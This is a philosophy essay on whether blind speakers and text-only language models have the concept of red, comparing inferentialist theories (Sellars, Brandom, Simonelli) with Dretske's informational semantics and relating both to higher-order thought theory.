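# Who Has the Concept of Red? Inferential-Role and Causal Theories of Color Concepts, Applied to Blind Speakers, Language Models and Higher-Order Thought Theory

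## The question and the ideas it rests on

A person has the concept of red if she can think thoughts that contain it, such as that a tomato is red or that the red cup is missing. Philosophers disagree about what gives anyone this ability. Some hold that it comes from reasoning correctly, so that anyone who concludes from "it's red" that the thing has a color and is not green all over has the concept. Others hold that her thoughts must have a lawful connection to red things. The disagreement bears on what people born blind understand by color words, and on whether a computer program that has learned only from text understands them at all. It also bears on higher-order thought theory, according to which nobody consciously sees red without some thought about seeing it.

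The English philosopher John Locke gave the standard example at the end of the seventeenth century. He described a studious blind man who had long tried to understand the names of colors, with the help of books and friends, and who one day boasted that he now understood what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked him what scarlet was, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke thought that a definition, which explains one word by several others, works only when the idea behind the word has parts for the other words to name. A blind man can learn what a statue is from a description because he knows shapes by touch. He cannot learn the word "rainbow" that way, though someone who already knew the colors could learn it from a description of the bands and their order. Locke held that the idea of scarlet has no parts, so a person can get it only by looking at something scarlet.

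The blind man had the word "scarlet" but had never had the experience of seeing the color. He also lacked some knowledge about it, though his friends could have supplied much of this by telling him which things are scarlet and how scarlet differs from pink. His comparing scarlet with a trumpet rather than a flute suggests he had gathered that it is a striking color. The story doesn't settle whether he also lacked the concept. For Locke the question hardly arose, because he thought only the eyes could deliver an idea of a color. David Hume thought the same about the blind. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, quotes both men as forerunners of today's philosophers who hold that some concepts are open only to people who have had the right experience, a view that Ball rejects.

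### What having a concept involves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts. The thought that blood is red and the thought that rust is red share a part, the concept of red. Researchers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. Cognitive scientists usually treat it as a mental representation, something like a word in the head. Some philosophers identify it with an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about cats, and others with an abstract meaning that many thinkers can grasp. Proponents of each view still have to explain what it takes to have a concept.

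Many theorists agree with the philosopher Gareth Evans that concepts must recombine freely. In an example from Shea's *Concepts* (2024), someone with the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think both that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji. Likewise, anyone with the concepts of red and of a violin can think that a violin is red, even if she has never heard of a red one. According to Ball, a thinker possesses a concept if she can exercise it in her thoughts.

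That is a low requirement. Hilary Putnam, whose examples did much to persuade philosophers to accept it, said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still believe that there were elms in the park. Ball and Shea both distinguish a concept from a *conception*, the information or beliefs that a thinker associates with it. Putnam had the concept of an elm but a thin conception of elms. A conception can also be wrong. Tyler Burge describes a man who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles. His belief is false because it is about arthritis, which is an inflammation of the joints. The trumpet comparison might likewise come from a bad conception of scarlet in someone who does have the concept.

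The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* adds a stricter condition, that having a concept should also bring the ability to tell its instances from other things. Someone with the concept of a tiger, for example, should be able to pick out tigers from fairly similar animals. Locke's blind man could not pick out scarlet things by himself, so he would seem to lack the concept of scarlet. But Putnam could not pick out elms, and it is hard to believe that someone who wonders whether there are elms in the park has no concept of an elm.

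Knowing a word is also different from having the concept it expresses. A child can learn to spell "vixen" and say it in a rhyme without being able to think anything about vixens. People can also have a concept without knowing a particular word for it, or any word at all. A painter may recognize a shade and mix it from memory without having a name for it, and a French speaker who has never met the English word "red" still has the concept. Fluent use of "red" is therefore evidence of the concept, often very good evidence, but a speaker could in principle have one without the other.

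### The color and the experience of it

"The tomato is red" is about a tomato, and it can be true in the dark with nobody looking. It requires a *color concept*, a concept of a property that things have. "I am seeing red" is about a mind and requires the *concept of a color experience*. It can be true when nothing red is nearby, as when someone hallucinates. The difference is easy to miss because English uses the same word in both sentences. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, calls the property of objects external redness and the property of experiences phenomenal redness, and remarks that experiences are not red in the sense in which apples are.

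A speaker might have the concept of a color without the concept of experiencing it. A small child who asks for the red cup, sorts red bricks from blue ones and corrects her brother when he gets them wrong has the concept of red if anybody does. But she may have no notion that people have experiences, in which case she can't think that a white wall looks red to her brother through his tinted glasses. She could lack that notion and still use the verb "see". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes a simple concept of seeing that involves no mental state, according to which "she sees green" means only that there is something green where her eyes are pointing.

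An adult can lack a color concept in a subtler way. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical truth about color vision but has never seen any color. Mary can think that tomatoes are red. She can also think about the experience of red as the quality that red things typically cause in normal people around her. Chalmers calls this kind of concept *relational* because it picks out the experience by its causes. On his account, when Mary first sees red she gains a *pure* concept, which picks out the experience by what it is like to have it. Only then can she learn that the quality red things cause in other people is *this* one. In *On Belief About Experiences*, Nida-Rümelin (1998) draws a related distinction between phenomenal and nonphenomenal beliefs about color experiences.

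So "she has no concept of seeing red" may mean that she cannot think about such experiences at all, or only that she cannot think about them in the way that someone who has had them can. The claim about Mary is the second, weaker one, and it depends on Chalmers's premise that no amount of physical information would let her work out what seeing red is like. Philosophers who reject that premise will doubt that the pure concept adds anything.

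Seeing red does not by itself tell someone which color is red. Nida-Rümelin imagines a counterpart to Mary, called Marianna, who leaves her colorless room for one with random splashes of unlabeled paint on the walls. Marianna has now seen red, and she has long known the word and many facts about the color, but she still can't say which splash is red. She can attend to one of her new experiences and wonder whether this is what it is like to see red, a question that Mary, as Ball describes the case, cannot ask.

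### Two families of theory

According to *inferential-role semantics*, the content of a concept depends on its role in inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of "vixen", where having the concept means being prepared to infer "it is a vixen" from "it is a female fox", and "it is a mammal" from "it is a vixen". Someone with the concept of red would likewise infer "red" from "scarlet" and "colored" from "red", and would refuse to call the same spot both red and green. Supporters disagree about whether the inferences that count are those a person tends to make or those she is entitled or ought to make. They also disagree about whether links to perception and action count. A narrow or "short-armed" version counts only moves from one thought or sentence to another. A "long-armed" version also counts what Wilfrid Sellars called *language-entry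 moves*, such as seeing a red light and saying "that's red", and moves from thought to action, such as braking.

Causal and informational theories instead explain a concept's content by its connection to the world. According to *informational semantics*, a concept has its content because its uses stand in a lawful or information-carrying relation to some property. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor are its best-known defenders. In a crude version, which neither would accept without changes, a concept is about whatever typically causes it to occur in thought, so a thinker has the concept of red if she has a concept that is typically triggered by red things. Her beliefs about red may help maintain this connection, but they do not determine what the concept refers to, so she can be badly wrong about red and still think about it. As stated, this version does not require the connection to run through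 her own eyes.

### Thoughts about one's own mind

The theory of consciousness that uses such concepts starts from the observation that people can perceive things without being conscious of perceiving them. David Armstrong's example is a driver who "comes to" after some miles on automatic pilot. She must have been seeing the road, or she would have crashed, but she was not aware of seeing it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, takes from common sense the principle that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of having it, which philosophers call the transitivity principle. Philosophers who accept the principle can disagree about what this awareness consists in, and one school takes it to be a kind of inner perception.

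*Higher-order thought theory*, which Rosenthal has defended since the 1980s, holds in its simplest form that a state is conscious when one has a suitable thought that one is in it. A visual perception of a red tomato is a *first-order state*, a state about the world. The thought "I am seeing red" is a *higher-order thought*, and when it accompanies the perception, the perception is conscious. Thoughts that rest on conscious inference are not suitable. For example, a woman who concludes from what her therapist tells her that she must be angry with her employer has a thought about her anger, but the anger may remain unconscious. The higher-order thought need not be conscious itself, and usually isn't. If it had to be, it would need a further thought about it, which would need another, and so on without end.

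The theory needs concepts of mental states because thoughts consist of concepts, and a thought can be about only what its concepts allow. Someone looking at a tomato who has the concept of red, but no concept of seeing, experiencing or seeming, can think that the tomato is red. That thought is about the tomato and does not make her aware of any state of her own. To think that she is *seeing* red, she also needs a concept of a mental state. Critics object that cats and babies seem to have conscious experiences but seem unlikely to have such concepts. Rocco Gennaro replied that an animal might lack the concept of experience and manage with a simpler concept of seeing green. But the simplest concept of seeing green is about where eyes are pointing, and a thought about the direction of one's eyes is not a thought about one's mind.

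If the theory is right, it matters a good deal what fixes the content of "seeing red" in such a thought. Inferential-role and causal theorists will explain differently why the thought is about seeing red and not about seeing green.

### A blind speaker and a text-only model

Two cases test these theories. One is a fluent speaker who has been blind from birth. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites evidence that blind children and adults use color words, and verbs like "look" and "see", in the right contexts. But such a speaker has no visual experience of color, and so cannot judge by looking that a thing is red. The *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a blind person who wants a shirt to match a pair of trousers. The person cannot touch, smell or taste the shirt's color, and so can learn it only through communication.

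The blind speaker has a body and four other senses, so she can hold the shirt whose color she is asking about and put it where she will find it again. She can ask a sighted friend whether it is the red one, and ask again if the answer surprises her. Because she hears, touches and tastes, she also knows from her own case what it is to have an experience. She can then easily form the thought that other people have a kind of experience she lacks, and that red things cause it in them. This gives her a relational concept of seeing red, much like Mary's.

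The other case is a *text-only language model*, a program that has learned only from written text, without images or other sensor data. It is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of writing. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) contrasts such training with the physical and social experience through which people acquire concepts. Shea describes the principle as individuating a word by the company it keeps, meaning the words that appear around it. "Red" appears in a great many contexts, since the training text includes more of what sighted people have written about strawberries, sunsets, traffic lights and wavelengths than any one person could read.

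A language model trained only on text has no eyes or other senses. If a user types that her shirt is red, the model can reply sensibly, but it can learn more about the shirt only through more text. A blind speaker can understand seeing by analogy with hearing, whereas we can't assume that the model has any experiences to base such an analogy on. Many current systems also learn from images. A text-only model is the more useful test because it must have learned whatever it can do with the word "red" from words.

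## The argument that inference is enough

A trainer could teach a parrot to say "That's red" whenever something red is in front of it. The parrot might be as reliable as a person, but few people would say that it had the concept of red. Robert Brandom uses this example in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* to introduce a theory of meaning that he developed from the work of Wilfrid Sellars. Unlike the parrot, a speaker blind from birth can reason about red things, but she can't respond to their color.

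### What the parrot lacks

Brandom compares the parrot with a thermostat and with a piece of iron that rusts in some surroundings but not others. All three sort their surroundings into kinds by responding to them differently. A person who reports that a ball is red does this too, but she also takes it to follow that the ball is colored. She would accept "it's scarlet" as a reason for her report, and she would withdraw the report if she came to believe the ball was green. The parrot does none of this reasoning. For Sellars, a response has conceptual content only if it has a place in what he called the game of giving and asking for reasons.

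An ordinary color report therefore requires two abilities, which Brandom distinguishes in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*. The speaker must be reliably disposed to respond differently to different colors, and she must grasp in practice what her report implies, what would support it and what would count against it.

The parrot example shows at most that inference is necessary for having a concept. A person might need both abilities, in which case inference would not be enough. Inferential-role theorists have other reasons for thinking content consists in inferential role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who accepts that table salt dissolves but doubts that sodium chloride does. The two terms refer to the same stuff, so the difference in her understanding of them seems to lie in the inferences she draws with each. We also tend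 to say that a foreign word means the same as an English one if speakers use it in the same way.

Most of these inferences don't depend on logic. Sellars called them *material inferences*, which are good because of the content of the words in them. In Brandom's example, someone who learns that Pittsburgh lies west of Princeton concludes that Princeton lies east of Pittsburgh. Brandom rejects the objection that this step relies on a hidden premise linking "west" and "east". He argues that we can explain logical validity in terms of material inference, but not the other way around. An inference is logically valid if it is good and stays good however we replace its nonlogical words. On this view, a child can master "red" by treating some inferences as good and others as bad, without knowing any logic.

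It also follows that nobody can have just one concept, since grasping a concept means grasping its connections to others. Few inferentialists would go as far as Sellars, who said that, in an important sense, a person has no concept of any observable property of physical objects unless she has the concepts of all of them.

Gilbert Harman developed a more psychological version of the theory. Sellars and Brandom describe the inferences a speaker ought to make or has a right to make, while Harman described how people actually think. He also counted perception and action as parts of a concept's role. On his view, a concept is the concept of red partly because of its role in perceiving red objects, just as the concept of danger gets part of its content from its effects on what people do.

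### Part of the role of "red"

A full account of the role of "red" would be very long. It would include at least these inferences:

- from "The ball is scarlet" to "The ball is red";
- from "The ball is red" to "The ball is colored";
- from "The ball is red all over" to "The ball is not green all over";
- from "The ball is red" and "The cube is pink" to "The ball is darker than the cube";
- from "Tom sees that the ball is red, in good light" to "The ball is red".

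Someone blind from birth can learn to make all of these inferences. The last one depends on the verb "see". Nobody can see that a ball is red unless it is red, so the inference would be good even without the words about the light. The light matters when Tom says only that the ball *looks* red to him. Sellars claims in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* that the concept of being green involves knowing the conditions in which to look at a thing to find out its color.

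Sellars illustrated this with a story about John, who works in a tie shop. When the shop installs electric lights, John begins to call blue ties green, and he discovers his mistake when he takes them outdoors. He learns to say "It looks green" instead. On Brandom's reading, John expresses his usual inclination to call the tie green but declines to endorse the claim that it is green.

A blind speaker has no such inclination, so she can't use "It looks green to me" as John does. But she can understand that he is inclined to call the tie green and shouldn't trust that inclination indoors, and she can advise him to take the tie to the door. So she seems to have the concept of looking green to someone, although she can't apply it to herself in the usual way.

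### Three grades of inferentialism

Brandom distinguished three versions of the theory in his book *Making It Explicit* (1994):

- *Weak inferentialism* holds that inferential connections are necessary for conceptual content.
- *Strong inferentialism* holds that a concept's role in inference, broadly understood, is sufficient for its content.
- *Hyper-inferentialism* holds that its role in inference, narrowly understood, is sufficient.

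Narrow inferences, like the five above, go from claims to claims. On the usual reading, the broad role also includes moves from perception to claims (language-entry moves) and from claims to actions.

Nearly everyone accepts the weak version, though Jerry Fodor and a few others do not. Brandom says he holds the strong one. Most commentators have thought hyper-inferentialism hopeless, at least for words like "red". Timothy Williamson, for example, objected that a theory based only on narrow inferences could not explain how words refer to things outside language.

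The blind speaker can make the narrow inferences, but she can't make language-entry moves such as going from seeing a red light to saying that it's red. If these moves aren't part of the role of "red", she can master the whole role. If they are, she can master only part of it, and whether she has the concept depends on whether each speaker must make the moves herself.

### What Sellars and Brandom say about people who can't report colors

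Some of what they say counts against her. Brandom writes that moves from sentence to sentence would be "empty" without language-entry moves, just as entry moves would be blind without inferences. In *Pragmatism Inferentialism and Modality* he says that Sellars takes observation reports to be essential to determining the contents of empirical concepts.

But Brandom says that people must exercise *some* of their concepts in perception. A blind speaker does this with "hot", "loud" and "round". She also shares a language with people who report colors by looking, so her use of "red" might depend on their entry moves without her having to make them herself.

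Sellars's treatment of theoretical concepts supports this more generous reading. He understood these as concepts that people can apply only by inference, but they are still real concepts. A blind speaker applies "red" in this way when she infers that a shirt is red from a friend's report or a label.

In *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom (2000) describes a physicist who sees hooked vapor trails in a cloud chamber and infers that mu mesons, a kind of subatomic particle, are present. With practice, she stops making the inference and reports mu mesons directly when she sees the trails. Brandom holds that she is now observing mu mesons. The inferential role of the concept she applies makes her report about mu mesons rather than vapor trails. She must have had that concept before she could use it in observation, because her earlier inferences required it. By the same reasoning, a blind woman who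 gained her sight and learned to identify red things by looking would have a new use for a concept she already had.

The same paper mentions blindness only once, briefly, to say that blind mammals can't respond differently to different colors. Brandom treats this ability as separable from the ability to make claims, so the remark doesn't imply that a blind person lacks color concepts. He also thinks observation requires no special kind of experience. Suppose a blind man has a sensor that buzzes one way for red and another for green. If he learned to say "That's red" without first thinking about the buzz, and knew he was reliable, he would count as observing the color, much as the physicist observes mu mesons.

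### Simonelli's case for hyper-inferentialism

In *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, Ryan Simonelli (2023) argues that an inferentialist theory should exclude language-entry moves. An inferentialist wants to explain what it is to think that something is red by setting out the rules for using "red". Suppose one of these rules is that anyone who sees a red ball may say "The ball is red". To understand this rule, we must already know which balls are red, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Simonelli concludes that strong inferentialism is circular.

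The strong inferentialist could give up explaining the content of "red" by rules alone. Michael Kremer, for example, says that inference and the experience of things as red must work together, and that neither is reducible to the other. Simonelli doesn't claim to refute this view, but he points out that it is only weak inferentialism. Someone who still wants to explain the content by rules alone must drop the entry rules, which leaves hyper-inferentialism.

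The theory still has to account for people's ability to tell by looking that things are red. Simonelli does this with *cross-perspectival inferences*, in which one person reasons about what another is in a position to see. Suppose Ruth, who is blind, knows that a red ball is in front of Tom and that the light is good. By Simonelli's definition, she may conclude that Tom is "positioned to see" that the ball is red. Because Tom is an adult, she may also take him to be a capable perceiver of colors unless she learns that he is color-blind. She may then conclude that he *sees* that the ball is red, and therefore knows it. On Brandom's account, when Ruth says that Tom knows this, she is saying that he is committed to the claim and has a right to it, and she is accepting the claim herself.

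More usefully, Ruth can reason when she doesn't yet know the color. Tom says that the ball is red, she believes that he is reliable about colors in this light, and she infers that it is red. She makes an inference in treating his report as authoritative, although Tom made none when he looked at the ball. Simonelli thinks that Brandom had this kind of inference in mind when he spoke of a "broad" role, and that Brandom is therefore a hyper-inferentialist in all but name. He reads Sellars in the same way, citing a passage according to which syntactical rules completely constitute the conceptual meaning of descriptive words. This reading is hard to reconcile with Brandom's statement that observation reports have an essential part in Sellars's theory, though Simonelli allows that Sellars gave entry transitions a part in "meaning" in some wider sense.

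In Simonelli's rules, a color-blind person is someone others reason about. He may stand in front of a red ball in good light and not see that it is red. But the rules don't prevent him from drawing the same inferences as everyone else, including the inference that he can't see the ball's color.

Critics worry that a language consisting only of such inferences would lose touch with the world. Simonelli answers that seeing a red ball still gives Tom the right to say that it is red, but the theory doesn't use that fact to explain what "red" means. Physical causes can also help explain why people came to have their rules for "red". Simonelli assigns these causes to *metasemantics*, the study of how words get their meanings, rather than what they mean. He believes that nothing has the property of being red as we ordinarily conceive of it, so he can't explain the rules by people's responses to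 that property.

The circularity argument seems weaker than Simonelli suggests. A strong inferentialist could describe the entry move without using the word "red", by specifying which mixtures of light dispose speakers to say it. Brandom allows physical descriptions of such dispositions, at least in basic cases. Simonelli could reply that this description explains how we came to have the rule and isn't part of what a speaker grasps, since people used color words long before anyone knew about wavelengths. But the strong inferentialist doesn't have to accept that a speaker must be able to grasp everything that fixes the content of her words.

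### Which inferences count?

Ruth and Tom believe different things about red. Tom thinks a certain dark red goes badly with orange, and Ruth has no opinion. If every inference a person would draw belongs to the meaning of her word, then they mean different things by "red". So do any two sighted people, and what Tom means changes when he learns that rust is a compound of iron. On the face of it, nobody could agree or disagree about whether something is red. This problem is called *holism*.

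Harman and Ned Block replied that people need only similar meanings, not identical ones, to understand each other. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that we have no way to measure the similarity. We would have to count the inferences that Ruth and Tom share, but two people make the same inference only if its premises and conclusion contain the same concepts. The reply therefore depends on shared concepts, which it was meant to do without.

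Another reply is that only some inferences fix meaning, such as the one from "red" to "colored". Inferentialists disagree about whether this is so, as Hlobil (2022) notes in *Teleo-Inferentialism*. It is hard to say what makes these inferences special. W. V. Quine argued that there is no principled line between sentences true by meaning and sentences that merely state well-known facts, and Fodor and Lepore accept his argument. Gauker (2025) complains more generally that Sellars does not clearly explain the moves and transitions that are supposed to give words their meaning.

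Brandom has an answer that the psychological version of the theory lacks, because he takes the role of "red" to consist of norms that a community maintains, not of each person's habits. Since the same norms govern their use of the word, Ruth and Tom can mean the same thing by it while disagreeing about what follows from what, and either of them can be mistaken. This leaves open which norms belong to the meaning of "red", but two people no longer need the same beliefs to share that meaning.

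If the inferential role of the concept of red contains only a few central inferences, a blind speaker surely has them, but if it contains everything that sighted people conclude from how things look, she may lack a large part of it.

### Do inferential roles compose?

People can understand "red violin" the first time they hear it. The usual explanation is that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. Fodor and Lepore argued that inferential roles don't combine this way. Someone might believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing this of brown things or cows in general. She will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but we couldn't have predicted this from the roles of "brown" and "cow". If meanings compose and inferential roles don't, meanings can't be inferential roles.

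The simplest reply is again to restrict the inferences that count. "It's a red violin" implies that the thing is colored, that it is not green all over and that it is a musical instrument. These inferences all come from the roles of "red" and "violin". The belief about brown cows isn't part of the meaning of "brown cow", so it doesn't count against the theory. But this reply depends on the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked.

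Brandom proposed a different answer in later work on logic. He showed how to calculate the roles of complex sentences, such as negations and conjunctions, from the roles of simpler sentences. The calculation may draw on many simpler sentences, including ones that aren't parts of the complex sentence. If such a method is enough for understanding new sentences, strict composition isn't necessary. This works well for "not" and "and", but it's less clear how it would work for joining an adjective to a noun, as in "red violin".

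Fodor and Lepore's argument applies to every word, so it gives no reason to treat a blind person's "red" differently from a sighted person's. But like the problem of holism, it pushes inferentialists to base meaning on fewer inferences, which makes their theory more vulnerable to the next objection.

### Swapping red and green

Suppose four hues are arranged in a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue, and a speaker knows nothing about them except which ones are neighbors. We can reinterpret her words so that "red" refers to green and "green" refers to red, while "yellow" and "blue" keep their meanings. Her belief that red is next to yellow then becomes a belief about green and yellow, which are also neighbors. Her belief that green is next to blue becomes a belief about red and blue, which are neighbors too. All four of her beliefs about neighbors stay true.

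The central inferences in the role of "red" also still hold. Red and green still exclude each other, and both are still colors. "Scarlet" can now refer to a shade of green such as emerald, so whatever is "scarlet" is still "red". Simonelli's cross-perspectival rules don't help, because he states them for any color word. If Tom is a capable perceiver of colors, the same rules apply to his seeing red and his seeing green. So the inferences seem to leave open which color she is thinking about.

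Of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four words to the four hues, eight keep the neighbors right. We can put "red" in any of the four places on the circle and "yellow" on either side of it, and "green" and "blue" then have only one possible place each. One of these eight assignments is correct, and another is the red-green swap.

Differences in lightness rule out most of the remaining assignments. Good examples of yellow are much lighter than good examples of red, green or blue. If the speaker knows this, "yellow" must refer to yellow, and "blue", its opposite on the circle, must refer to blue. That leaves only the correct assignment and the one that swaps red and green.

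She might also know how many shades people can distinguish between one hue and the next. The World Color Survey, a study of color naming in 110 languages, used a chart with 40 hues in steps meant to look roughly equal. The best examples of red, yellow, green and blue usually fall at about the 1st, 9th, 17th and 29th places. Counting around the hue circle, yellow is therefore eight steps from both red and green, and blue is twelve steps from both. These numbers also distinguish yellow from blue, but swapping red and green still leaves everything she knows unchanged.

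Finer facts do break it. On the Munsell lightness scale, where black is 0 and white is 10, the best examples of red are at about 4 and those of green at about 5. The most vivid reds are also further from gray, counted in visible steps, than the most vivid greens.

| What the speaker knows | Assignments left out of 24 | Does the red-green swap survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Which hues are neighbors | 8 | Yes |
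| Also that yellow is the lightest | 2 | Yes |
| Also the number of hue steps between neighbors | 2 | Yes |
| Also that the best reds are slightly darker than the best greens | 1 | No |

So the structure of color distinguishes red from green, but only by small differences, and people disagree somewhat about which shades are the best examples. It would be strange if a blind speaker's thoughts were about red only because she had learned a fact about lightness that most sighted people have never heard of. The word "lighter" also needs an interpretation. She can connect it with the heat she feels, since dark surfaces get hotter in the sun than light ones.

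She has a much easier way to rule out the swap. She believes that ripe tomatoes are red and that grass is green, and she knows tomatoes and grass by touch, taste and smell. If her "red" referred to green and her "green" to red, both beliefs would be false. So if we should prefer an interpretation that makes most of her beliefs true, her "red" refers to red. But these beliefs look like ordinary facts about tomatoes and grass rather than part of the meaning of "red". An inferentialist who limited the role to a few central inferences to deal with holism or composition can't easily appeal to them.

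Strong inferentialists can answer the swap directly by pointing out that sighted speakers say "red" when they look at tomatoes and not when they look at grass, and that these entry moves are part of the role. A hyper-inferentialist following Simonelli can say that the connection between the word and colored things is part of the explanation of how the word got its meaning. That may be so, but people's causal contact with colored things would then still help settle which color they are talking about. Block responded to problems of this kind by giving meaning a second factor, concerned with reference, alongside inferential role.

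### The verdict on the blind speaker

On weak inferentialism, the blind speaker's reasoning shows that she meets one condition for having the concept of red, but it can't show that she has the concept. If the further condition is experience of red things as red, as Kremer's view suggests, she lacks it. Christopher Peacocke also ties the ordinary concept of red to visual experience. But a weak inferentialist could equally accept some other connection to red things as the further condition.

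Under strong inferentialism, whether a blind speaker has the same concept of red as a sighted person depends on whose entry moves count. If each speaker has to make her own, the blind speaker has only part of the role, so her concept might be very similar to a sighted person's but not the same. Harman's version suggests this reading, since he looked for content in the workings of a person's own mind. If the entry moves belong to the norms of a shared language, as Brandom's emphasis on social norms suggests, she can have the same concept as her neighbors and rely on them for the reports. The second reading is more plausible, because on the first, most people would lack the concept of a mu meson that physicists have.

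According to hyper-inferentialism, she has the concept of red as long as she has mastered enough of the inferences. She also has a concept of *seeing* red, because she can infer when Tom sees that a ball is red and what follows if he does. This is a concept of finding something out by sight, and it need not include any idea of what the experience is like.

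## The argument that a lawful link to colors is required

Someone who knows little more than the order of the hues could mean green by "red", and most of her inferences would still be good. A causal theorist can rule this out by saying that her word "red" refers to red because red things, not green things, lead people to use it. This works well for sighted speakers. For a speaker blind from birth, the theorist has to find some other connection between red things and her thoughts, or conclude that she has no thoughts about red.

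Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor both required a lawful connection, one that also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If a shirt is red, it matters what the speaker would have thought had it been green.

### When a signal carries information

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) gives the example of a thermometer that reads 72°F. The thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it hangs in, but not about the temperature of another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would still read 72°F if that other room were colder.

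He defines the relation in terms of probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when two conditions hold:

- the probability that *s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*, is 1;
- the probability that *s* is *F*, given *k* alone, is less than 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a blind woman knows she has packed only two shirts, a red one and a blue one, and a friend tells her that the shirt in her hand isn't blue. This remark carries the information that the shirt is red for her, but not for someone who knows nothing about what she packed.

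Dretske has several reasons for his strict requirement of a probability of 1. Suppose .9 were enough. A signal might make it .91 probable that a shirt is red and .91 probable that it is cotton. If the two are independent, the probability that it is both is only about .83. The signal would then carry the information that the shirt is red and the information that it is cotton, but not the information that it is both.

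Dretske also wants information to be preserved when it is passed along a chain. If the sound in his ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. He calls this the *xerox principle*. With a threshold below 1, every link in a chain could meet the standard while the chain as a whole failed it. Finally, any lower threshold seems arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that she has the information that it is red.

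Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that hardly anything in the real world meets this condition. Geiger counters miss some particles and sometimes click when there are none, but physicists still learn from them. Cases like the shirt did not trouble him, since we often trust a combined conclusion less than its parts. He also accepted that information decays along a chain, because people expect errors in copies and allow for them.

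Dretske answers that we always hold some conditions fixed when we work out what information a signal carries. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but we ignore this possibility when we say that the needle shows the voltage. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. He calls the fixed conditions *channel conditions* and admits that the choice of which conditions to include is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

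### One hundred objects

An example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. A table holds 15 tomatoes and 85 cups. Of these 100 objects, 20 are red (12 tomatoes and 8 cups). Three people go through the objects one at a time and judge which are red.

The first person is sighted. She picks out 19 of the 20 red things and also judges an orange cup to be red, because it stands in a shadow. The second is blind, and a helper tells her only what kind of object each one is. She judges all the tomatoes to be red and none of the cups. The third is also blind, but she has a device that plays a recording of a color word when she holds it against a surface. With it, she picks out 18 of the red things and also two brown cups, because she didn't hold the device flat against them.

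| Who judges | Red things judged red | Other things judged red | Probability of red, given the judgment "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted speaker | 19 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 19/20 = .95 |
| Blind speaker told only the kind | 12 of 20 | 3 of 80 | 12/15 = .80 |
| Blind speaker with the device | 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 18/20 = .90 |

Before any judgment, the probability that an object is red is .20, so all three do much better than chance. But none of them reaches 1, so Dretske's condition, taken strictly, excludes them all. Even the sighted speaker, at .95, is barely better off than the person with the bag of balls. A threshold of .9 would admit the sighted speaker and the device user, and a threshold of .8 would admit all three, but it is hard to see what would justify either number.

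If we instead treat good light as a channel condition and leave out the cup in the shadow, the sighted speaker is right every time she judges something red. The device's user is also right every time if we require the device to lie flat. But the other blind speaker made her three mistakes because some tomatoes are green, not because anything went wrong in how she learned what each object was.

If we took the green tomatoes off the table, she too would be right whenever she judged something red. But if someone painted a red tomato white, the sighted speaker and the device user would stop judging it to be red, and she would not. Her judgments about these objects depend on their kind, not their color, even when all her judgments are correct.

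Still, her opinion about tomatoes in general does depend on their color. She got it from sighted people, who would have told her something else if ripe tomatoes had been blue. So there is a link between the color of tomatoes and her thoughts, although she can't use it to learn the color of the particular tomato in front of her.

The table also doesn't show who has the concept of red. Dretske uses his condition to say when a belief amounts to knowledge. Someone can have a concept and still often be wrong when she applies it. Dretske mentions a gullible man who will believe anyone who tells him there are elephants in the backyard. The man's beliefs are unreliable, but they are still about elephants.

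### Learning, functions and error

A signal can't carry the information that something is red unless the thing is red, but a person can believe that something is red when it isn't. Dretske therefore needs another step to get from information to concepts, and he uses learning to supply it.

A teacher shows a child some birds and some things that aren't birds, and corrects the child's mistakes. Eventually something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. After that, if she sees an airplane and says "bird", she is wrong, because the airplane has set off a structure that developed to carry information about birds. Dretske compares this to a map, where a patch of blue ink means water even if the mapmaker put it in the wrong place.

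The lessons alone may not determine which concept the child has learned. Every sample of water a teacher presents also contains oxygen, so the lessons fit the concept of oxygen as well as the concept of water. Dretske proposes testing the child on rust and air. If she doesn't respond to them as she does to water, she was never sensitive to oxygen. Similarly, we could test a sighted child who had learned "red" only from tomatoes by showing her a red cup.

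Dretske does not discuss blind people in the *Précis*. He describes learning from examples as an elementary way to get a concept, which leaves room for other ways. He separates concepts from sensory experience. He guesses that a two-year-old's experience of a garden is as rich as an adult's, though she can form far fewer beliefs about what she sees. To believe that something is an apple, a person must pick one piece of information out of a rich experience and discard the rest, such as the apple's size and position. A friend who says "It's red" gives a blind listener one piece of information that someone has already picked out.

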